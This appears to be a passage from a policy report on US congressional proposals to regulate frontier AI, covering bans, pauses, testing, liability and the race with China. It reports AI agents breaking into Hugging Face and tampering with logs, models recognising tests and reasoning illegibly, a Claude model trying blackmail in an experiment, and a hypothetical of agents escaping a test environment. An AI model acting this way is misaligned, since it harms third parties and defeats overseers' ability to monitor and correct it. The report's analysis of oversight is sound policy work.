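The private briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra followed on September 16, and The Next Web listed a pause among the planned topics. It is unclear how many senators Sanders won over. He had billed the event as bipartisan, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says only that he hosted colleagues. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark afterwards told Fox News Digital he wanted an "FDA for AI", which is closer to what Marcus had proposed in 2023 than to a ban.

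Sanders had already announced his own answer on September 3. It made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, a week before Hawley's hearing. The bill has four main parts:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, ever.
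- Work on "advanced" AI would stop at once. Advanced means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
- After that, developers would need a charter from the department. They would submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.
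- People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Casar argued that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck," while Sanders relied heavily on the companies' own statements. Sanders argued that their leaders admit they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, so it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, also lists the companies' promises to stop. OpenAI and Meta had each said they would halt development if they couldn't make a system safe enough, and Anthropic had said it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. On this reading, the bill would hold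 the companies to those promises.

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call names any other member who joined the launch. Khanna issued a statement that day, but he asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Several AI company employees did endorse the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had called for a deal with China to end "reckless competition", praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured".

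### Kokotajlo and automated AI research

Kokotajlo gave Hawley's subcommittee a more specific reason to slow down. He said OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, so that AI systems design and train their successors. AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and Kokotajlo put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

People now act like managers of AI employees, he said. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. An error in one generation of AI could then pass to the next before anyone noticed. If a model with the wrong goals helped train its replacement, people would be relying on that model to report the problem.

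He expected faults to become harder to detect, for three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test proves less. Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but they seem to be losing that ability. And models are getting so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence. He quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not."

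Kokotajlo asked for greater transparency and for companies to use less of their computing power on AI research and development. Recent estimates put that share at around half for both OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggested cutting it to, for example, 10%, and using the rest for customers and safety research.

After the cut, a company that now uses 50 of its 100 units of computing power for research would use 10, and the amount for everything else would rise from 50 to 90. Research would have a fifth of its former computing power, and everything else would have 80% more.

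With a fifth of the computing power, research might slow by less than a factor of five, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's progress would take five years. If progress followed the square root of computing power, it would take about two years and three months. Nobody knows the right formula, and better AI researchers would get more out of each chip.

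If the company doubles its chips every year, research would always have a fifth of what it would have had without the rule, but its 10% share would still grow from 10 units to 20, 40 and 80. It would pass the 50 units research has today after about two years and four months, so a fixed percentage only delays research. To hold research at 10 units, the government would have to halve the permitted share every year.

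The cut would also fall more heavily on experiments than on training new models. Suppose that training the next big model takes 30 units for three months, or 90 unit-months, and counts as research. The company used to have 600 unit-months a year for research and would now have 120. It could still train the model, but it would have only 30 unit-months left for all other experiments, down 94% from 510. New models might keep arriving for a while even as the search for better methods slowed sharply. If the government applied the limit month by month, training would take nine months and leave nothing for experiments during that time.

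A share limit wouldn't affect models already in use, or ideas that need little computing power to test. It might also help AI researchers outside the company by making the company's models cheaper. It wouldn't guarantee human supervision either. Kokotajlo warned of groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so that attacked Hugging Face, and a fifth of several hundred thousand agents is still far more than people can watch.

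His answer to some of this was to judge the policy by its results. If companies were really "pacing the frontier", as he said Altman, Amodei and Musk had all agreed they should, progress towards automated research would slow. This is a better test than a company's own account of its chip use, provided someone independent measures the progress.

### Four different demands

Sanders told the Associated Press that it didn't take a genius to say "slow it down". In a statement on his bill, which Stan quotes, he said that slowing down isn't enough when you're driving toward a cliff: "You hit the brakes." Slowing down and stopping are different policies, and his bill also contains a permanent ban.

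| Demand | Who asked for it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | Signatories of the March 2023 letter | The calendar, after at least six months |
| Conditional halt | Marcus, for wide release; Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, for new data centres; Sanders and Casar, for advanced AI | A good safety case; new federal laws; a staffed department with rules |
| Slower pace | Kokotajlo | He named no end point in his spoken testimony |
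| Permanent ban | Sanders and Casar, for superintelligence | Only a new act of Congress |

Altman's question about what happens after six months is a good objection to a timed pause, but it does not apply to a conditional halt, which ends when someone meets the condition. He accepted the principle of such a halt when he said OpenAI might one day have to stop.

A conditional halt is open to manipulation because whoever controls the condition controls how long the halt lasts. Under the Sanders bill, a president who wanted the pause to last could leave posts in the department empty. A president who disliked it, as Donald Trump presumably would, could fill the posts quickly and adopt weak rules. Neither course would show whether advanced AI had become safe. Marcus's condition is better in this respect because it concerns the model itself.

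A slowdown is easier to accept than a permanent ban, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If researchers never learn to control superintelligence, slowing down only postpones the problem. A ban would address that possibility, but it would also give up any benefits of a controllable superintelligence, which Russell thought could be enormous.

### Definition, verification and enforcement

The ban's biggest drafting problem is its definition of superintelligence, which is much looser than Kokotajlo's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of late 2026 arguably qualify already. If a court agreed, the permanent ban would cover products companies sell today, although Casar says the bill wouldn't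 pause all AI.

Another part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no one can test it directly. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities, as Roll Call describes them, such as deceiving humans or helping to design weapons. Examiners can test for those, but some current models probably already have them.

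The pause has a clearer boundary, because developers can count operations. Sanders and Casar set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, compared with 10²⁶ in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an earlier bill about testing that lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause threshold is just below the model that the 2023 letter used as its limit. By 2026 it covers many models that few people, if any, think could overthrow a government. Supporters can reply that a temporary rule should err on the side of caution, which is reasonable if the pause is in fact temporary.

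Inspectors would also have to check that companies obeyed. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A company with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. With 200,000, it would take less than a day and a half. Because the whole run could then happen between two monthly inspections, inspectors would need continuous records of what the chips were doing.

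Kokotajlo's limit would need even more detailed records, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day. Companies could relabel capability research as safety research or customer work. A ban based on models' abilities avoids this problem but depends on tests, so Kokotajlo's own warning about models that recognise tests applies to it. He would say this is a reason to slow down before testing stops working, but it is also a reason to doubt that a regulator could tell when to end a halt.

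The Sanders bill would create a department with the power to make companies stop, which Booker found missing in 2023. But the pause would start before the department existed, so the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce it at first, without the new department's experts. Prison terms might still work well against large companies, because a frontier model takes many people to build, some employees already support the ban, and few would risk 20 years in prison for an employer's training run.

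Small groups working with downloaded models would be harder to police, and American law can't by itself stop a developer in China. To deal with bad actors, Russell suggested making chips that run only software that comes with a proof of its safety. This is more practical than watching every programmer because only a few companies make advanced chips. But nobody can yet write such a proof for a large language model, so for now the rule would amount to a ban on all of them.

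## The case for mandatory testing, disclosure and liability without a licence

Several witnesses wanted Congress to impose binding duties on AI developers without giving any agency the power to refuse them permission to build. A company could build any system as long as it ran certain tests, disclosed certain facts and paid for the damage it caused. Courts and existing agencies could enforce much of this, so Congress wouldn't have to set up a new regulator first. Some of these witnesses would also have accepted licensing.

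### Rules for uses of AI

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, offered the mildest version in May 2023, which she called "precision regulation". Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risk to people. A system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job would face far more rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

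The government would specify which uses of AI it considered high-risk. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's likely effects, including any bias, and attest that they had done so. For example, a bank that wanted to use a model to score loan applications might test whether the model turned down similar applicants from different groups at different rates. The bank would then sign a statement about the assessment, but would not need anyone's approval.

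Regulating AI by its uses draws on the expertise of existing US regulators. A banking regulator, for example, knows what unfair lending looks like. But these rules have little effect before a company deploys a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, and a list of high-risk uses such as lending and hiring wouldn't have covered this incident.

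### Tests before release

In his opening statement of July 25, 2023, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that new models should have to pass demanding safety tests before the public could use them. Outside organisations and the government's national security experts would do some of the testing. He also wanted better protection against theft at every stage from chips to finished models.

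Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether models could supply steps that textbooks and search engines leave out. Government experts can test for that without publishing the questions, which is a good reason to involve national security staff.

He admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that it was hard to find every bad behaviour in a model before releasing it widely. He proposed more funding for research on measurement, including at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that research succeeds, passing a test mainly shows that examiners didn't find the dangers they looked for.

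Amodei compared his plan to the rules for cars and airplanes, but American law regulates the two differently. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without government approval. The regulator checks some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall. An aircraft maker first needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify each new design. If the government decides which models pass, Amodei's plan resembles the aircraft system and is effectively a licensing requirement.

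### Hartzog's case against half measures

Woodrow Hartzog's complaint about box-checking was part of a broader warning to senators in September 2023 against settling for "half measures". He discussed three that he considered worthwhile: transparency, reducing bias and ethical principles. But knowing how a harmful system works doesn't stop a company from using it. A facial recognition system that works equally well on every group is fairer, but it is also a better tool for mass surveillance. Companies can announce ethical principles for free, and have little reason to give up profits for them.

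Hartzog wanted firm legal duties for AI companies. A duty of loyalty would forbid them from using AI against the interests of the people who trust them. Duties of care and confidentiality would require reasonable precautions and limit what companies do with personal information. He also wanted bans on some of the most dangerous practices, and rules on how companies design their systems. He rejected the idea that technology is neutral and only its users can be at fault.

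A companion chatbot might detect that a user is lonely and use this to sell a more expensive subscription. A duty of loyalty would require the company to stop, whereas a transparency rule might only require it to disclose the practice somewhere in its terms.

A duty of loyalty works best where a company has a relationship with the person it harms. If a stranger's AI agent wrecks a business's servers, the business never trusted the AI company with anything, so it would have to rely on a duty of care or some other form of liability.

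### What insiders can report

Tests and disclosures are useful only if companies are honest about them. On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had watched companies make decisions about testing and disclosure. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in 2023, and William Saunders had worked on the company's technical staff. Margaret Mitchell had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

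Saunders gave a good example of something only an insider would know. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outside examiners could have tested GPT-4 for months without discovering this, because the fault was in the company's security.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct. A company that guards a model badly may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it could lose their job and have no remedy. Saunders and other current and former AI company staff had made this point in an open letter that June. Contracts were another obstacle, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

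To close this gap, a law would have to protect reports of serious danger as well as reports of crime, override contracts that forbid such reports, and name someone in government to receive them. The recipient would also need the expertise to judge them.

Toner told senators that her time on the board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake. Besides whistleblower protection, she asked for these measures:

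- transparency requirements for high-stakes systems;
- a strong industry of independent auditors;
- research on how to measure and test AI;
- more technical expertise in government;
- clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

Mitchell emphasised documentation. She had helped invent the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Harris told senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth. He also urged them to turn the Blumenthal-Hawley framework into law, so he can't be counted as an opponent of licensing.

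Protecting whistleblowers costs little and exposes problems that no examiner thought to look for. But it depends on an employee noticing the problem, which becomes less likely as AI agents do more of the work.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee returned to these ideas on September 30, 2026, in a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments weren't enough.

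Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that its makers should be liable if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to Liu's report. He scorned executives who warned that their technology was out of control and then asked for an exemption from antitrust law. He complained that they wanted regulation only if they could write it themselves (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

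Hawley's slogan describes strict liability, under which a company pays no matter how careful it was. But he also spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", and to prove recklessness a victim must show that the company ignored a serious risk. The choice between these standards could decide most cases.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought victims could already use some old laws. State courts hear claims for negligence and defective products, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. He praised judge-made law for adapting to new situations, but told Liu that relying on it would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better.

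Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested changing the federal hacking law to let victims sue over attacks by AI agents. These proposals would give companies a stronger reason to prevent attacks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators defended liability at the hearing for the same reason.

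**Hobbhahn on evaluation.** Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers with the same access as employees test models throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before, gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough:

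- A company may use a model internally long before release, when it could already cause serious harm.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- Models may recognise that someone is testing them.

Hobbhahn also wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away models were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened. The year before, researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. Hobbhahn called training other models to translate such reasoning "very brittle".

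Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so Hobbhahn had an interest in Congress requiring it. His argument is still sound, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and an examiner who waited for the finished model would have missed it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies had promised earlier that month to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Because the promise was voluntary, the companies could still decide the details. On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released a letter to OpenAI about the outside investigation of the break-in, which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed the investigators data from only one week of the operation. A legal right of access would at least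 stop a company from choosing which week of data investigators can see.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked for more public disclosure of what models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He stressed in his written statement that policymakers needed reliable facts about how AI systems have actually behaved (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Kim worried that nobody knew how many incidents there had been, because companies might never report them.

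According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Ohm said current law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile group exploits them. California is a partial exception. A 2025 state law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into a company and copies its files.

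Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and tried more than 2,800 login credentials. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Gaudette said AI was mostly making existing kinds of attack faster and easier. Many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He wanted better rules for sharing information about threats, and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack. These measures would be useful under any of the proposals, since a developer's liability doesn't maintain the water supply. Because the Monterrey case also involved a human attacker, a court would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the AI's developer.

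Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, while two Republican colleagues focused more on competing with China. Blumenthal promoted Hawley's bill to create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Kokotajlo's request to slow automated AI research went further than any reported proposal from the other witnesses.

### Who pays when an agent breaks something

Suppose Larkfield, the company from the licensing example, is testing a team of L-5 agents. The agents escape the test environment and break into the servers of Marlow Freight, a haulage company that has never done business with Larkfield. They delete its records, which costs Marlow $2 million.

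Whatever claim Marlow brings, it has to prove its loss and show that Larkfield's agents caused it. That may be difficult, because Painter testified that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to interfere with logs and disguise what they had done. Much of the remaining evidence would be on Larkfield's computers, so Marlow might learn whom to sue only if Larkfield had a duty to keep records and report incidents.

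The rest depends on the type of claim. The details vary between states.

| Claim | What else Marlow must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Larkfield owed Marlow a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care | No settled standard for containing AI agents |
| Product liability | L-5 is a product, and it was defective when Larkfield supplied it | Larkfield hadn't supplied L-5 to anyone |
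| Strict liability | The law applies strict liability to this kind of activity or harm | Congress or a court would have to extend it to AI agents |

American judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a safer test environment costs $500,000 a year, and without it there is a 10% chance each year of an escape that does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the precaution. By this comparison, Larkfield acted reasonably in going without it, and Marlow bears the loss.

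Now suppose other companies have reported similar escapes, and the estimated chance rises to 40%. The expected damage is $800,000, so Larkfield should have paid for the safer environment. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows how incident reports can help later victims. If companies keep their escapes secret, each can keep saying it had no reason to expect one.

Marlow might still lose. In many states, a stranger can't recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim, and Larkfield could argue that deleting data doesn't damage physical property. If Marlow had left its default passwords in place, a court might also reduce the award.

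Product liability focuses on the product more than on the company's conduct. A victim who blames a bad design often has to show that a safer design was practical, which raises many of the same arguments as reasonable care. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill would help Marlow more if a Larkfield customer had been running the agents, because product liability normally applies to companies that sell or distribute something, and Larkfield was still testing L-5.

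Under strict liability, Marlow would not have to prove that the developer took too few precautions. Courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. But Ohm's version covers physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so an ordinary haulage company that lost its records might not qualify. A hospital or a power company would have a much better claim. Another bill, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties like Marlow to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

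#### Why criminal law fits badly

If a Larkfield employee had broken into Marlow's servers on purpose, prosecutors could charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Ohm told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached.

Prosecution is difficult because it requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't rely on the Act as it stands to bring charges in such cases.

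Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagreed. He argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. His argument is persuasive about carelessness but weaker under the hacking law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that they are breaking into Marlow's.

The Act also lets victims sue already, but they have to show a violation, which again raises the question of intent. They can't sue under the Act for negligent software design. A new right to sue would therefore have to change both rules to help Marlow much.

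Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to address this problem. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the attack. For Marlow, this is closer to negligence than to "you break it, you pay for it", since Larkfield could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

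### Objections and replies

Courts award damages only after the harm is done, and the prospect of paying them may not outweigh the reward for being first. Suppose Larkfield would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing L-5 early, but this would add a 5% chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm is $25 billion, so Larkfield would wait if it expected to pay in full. But if Larkfield is worth only $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $2.5 billion and releasing early is still profitable. Liability also might not work if people permanently lost control of an AI system, because there might be no courts to award damages.

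Supporters of liability have some good replies. Congress could require developers to buy insurance, so that they paid for part of a distant risk through annual premiums, though insurers' money is limited too. It could punish executives personally, as Murphy wants, so that a company's profits wouldn't cover the penalty. Courts can also order a company to stop doing something. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California the day before Hawley's hearing, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers rather than money. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

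None of these replies fully addresses a disaster whose damages would be too large for anyone to pay. That risk requires some check before the harm occurs, which is the best argument for adding compulsory tests.

Opponents of compulsory tests worry that they will turn into licensing. If Larkfield can't release L-5 until government examiners pass it, a shortage of examiners has the same effect as a refusal. People also easily confuse the two policies. When Ted Cruz asked in May 2025 about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* quotes a press account that described him as rejecting any requirement for developers to vet their systems before release, which is a much milder rule than prior approval.

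Congress can keep testing separate from licensing if it writes the law carefully. It could follow the system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own products and the government can order recalls. Or it could set a deadline, after which a company may release its model unless the government persuades a court to stop it. Both put the burden of proof back on the government. But a recall, like revoking a licence, can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

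Hartzog, by contrast, objects that a test with no consequences is just another formality. Liability could supply the consequences. If an embedded evaluator warned Larkfield in writing that its test environment was weak, and Larkfield carried on, it would find it very hard to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. But the threat of liability would also give Larkfield a reason to keep evaluators away from awkward questions, so the evaluators would need a legal right to choose what they examine.

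## Would American limits hand the lead to China?

A licence requirement or pause imposed by Congress would bind American companies but have little power over developers in China. Members of both parties have worried about this since April 2023, when a Senate panel first discussed a pause. Their objection could hold even if limits did no harm to the American economy.

The argument has three premises:

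1. A limit would slow American companies down.
2. China would not slow down as well.
3. The country that leads in frontier AI gains a decisive advantage.

People who favour limits dispute different parts of the argument that limits would hand the lead to China. Some say safety rules would slow development only a little. Others think the United States could slow China, either through an agreement or by withholding chips. Others doubt that anyone can win a race to superintelligence, because a system that nobody controls would also endanger the country that built it.

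### Rounds's question about a pause

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised this argument with three witnesses on April 19, 2023, four weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter. The hearing was mainly about military uses of AI. Rounds thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He asked whether other countries would even consider stopping, and what would happen if America slowed down while Congress worked on policy.

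All three witnesses opposed a pause. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, said it would be "close to impossible" to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify. He also found it unclear how the United States would use the time. He wanted democracies to keep the lead and thought guardrails would help, because allies were looking to America for guidance.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what a pause would change in "five months and 29 days", except to give the adversary an advantage. He said China already required generative models to display "socialist characteristics", and he didn't want such systems to become the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso of the cybersecurity company Shift5 expected America's adversaries to keep developing AI during a pause, so the United States would fall behind in military applications and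 lose its influence over the ethics of using them.

No one on the panel supported a pause, but the panel wasn't hostile to regulation. Earlier in the hearing, Matheny had called for a "licensing regime", almost a month before Altman did. It would cover the most capable models and the computing power used to build them. He also proposed research on controls inside AI chips that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards. Such chips would remove much of the difficulty he saw in verifying a pause, because inspectors would no longer have to guess what a foreign data centre was doing.

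Matheny also gave the best reason to think that speed could help China. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. A thief who copies a finished model gets the benefit of its training without paying for it. Saunders's 2024 testimony about weak security at OpenAI suggests that this worry was realistic.

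### Two races with China

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a 100-minute hearing on the subject on June 25, 2025. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), gives the full title as "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, came closest to defending the whole argument. He said America could lose by giving in to its fears and slowing down until China overtook it, or by carelessly letting China take its innovations. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. But when a member asked what mistakes Congress might make, the first one he named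 was leaving everything to the market.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disputed the premise that safety measures slow AI development. He told Johnson that he had seen no such trade-off so far, and that airbags and seat belts had made the car market bigger. His view is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers. It is less plausible for a hidden danger, such as a model's ability to help design a virus, because few customers would pay extra to have it removed.

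Clark himself described a trade-off between safety and speed later in the hearing. Khanna asked whether outsiders should have to verify the safety of some high-risk AI applications. Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early for a requirement and wanted experts to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year. He also expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. If agreeing on the tests took a year, Congress would have had only about six months to make them compulsory before powerful AI arrived. The blogger thezvi thought Clark should simply have answered yes to Khanna's question.

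Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told the committee that America was in two races with China. He wanted America to win the first, which was for commercial, military and political power. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result.

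The third premise fits the contest for power, where one country's gain is often the other's loss. It may fail for superintelligence, because both countries could lose. Beall therefore wanted to compete hard with China while preparing to agree limits with it. His plan included:

- stronger controls on exports of AI chips, and wider sales of American AI to friendly countries;
- a classified government programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation;
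- a "narrow dialogue" with China, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, about limits that each side could verify.

Rivals can make deals like this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. But a deal is harder here because both of Beall's races involve the same models. A more capable coding model helps a company win customers and automate the design of its next model. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall for a red line, Beall named the point at which an AI system can build its own successors. Fifteen months later, Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to automate research in that way.

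Waiting until the danger is imminent also leaves little time to build an inspection system. Beall seemed aware of this, saying that governments act either too early or too late when technology changes exponentially.

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Beall said thousands of state bills would slow America down, and that he would ideally combine federal guardrails with preemption of state laws. He added that lax rules on nuclear energy might have led to an accident, then to an overreaction in which the country lost much of its nuclear power. If AI is similar, modest rules now could help American companies move faster in ten years.

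### Members who raised superintelligence

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, stated the third premise most boldly. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its own systems. If her fear is justified, neither limits on American companies nor an American lead can protect America on its own. She ran out of time and asked for written answers.

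Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a machine army and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. He wanted neither American nor Chinese AI released "until we know it is safe". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark tried to reassure him by pointing out that American companies publish such research, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

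Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that American rules wouldn't be enough and the world needed something like a Geneva Convention for the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought such an agreement was a long way off. Moulton also thought America had to win the race, because it would be hard for it to set rules if it fell behind. That is a good argument for having bargaining power, but it doesn't show how large a lead is enough.

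Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness would have been unthinkable only months earlier. thezvi was also encouraged, but complained that most of the discussion took the need to "win" for granted.

### Gallego's doubt and Khanna's virtual hearing

Senators returned to the argument at Hawley's hearing on September 30, 2026. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards. Liu quoted her as saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

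Gallego doubted "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run wild in its economy. The Communist Party does have an obvious interest in controlling software that acts on its own, but it could ban risky agents from public use and still let laboratories train more capable models, which is what worried Ernst.

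A week earlier, on September 23, Khanna had led an unofficial hearing where participants argued for changing China's behaviour through diplomacy. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats announced it as a "virtual hearing" that Khanna would convene as ranking member, and a ranking member can't call a formal hearing. Revell was therefore wrong to call it a House hearing without qualification. Khanna held another session on China and AI in December, which IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) called a "shadow hearing", a better name.

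Khanna timed the September session for the day before Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. He wanted the two countries to pace AI development together and to address loss of control. Miriam Vogel, chief executive of the nonprofit EqualAI, argued that effective governance doesn't slow innovation. She also cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises.

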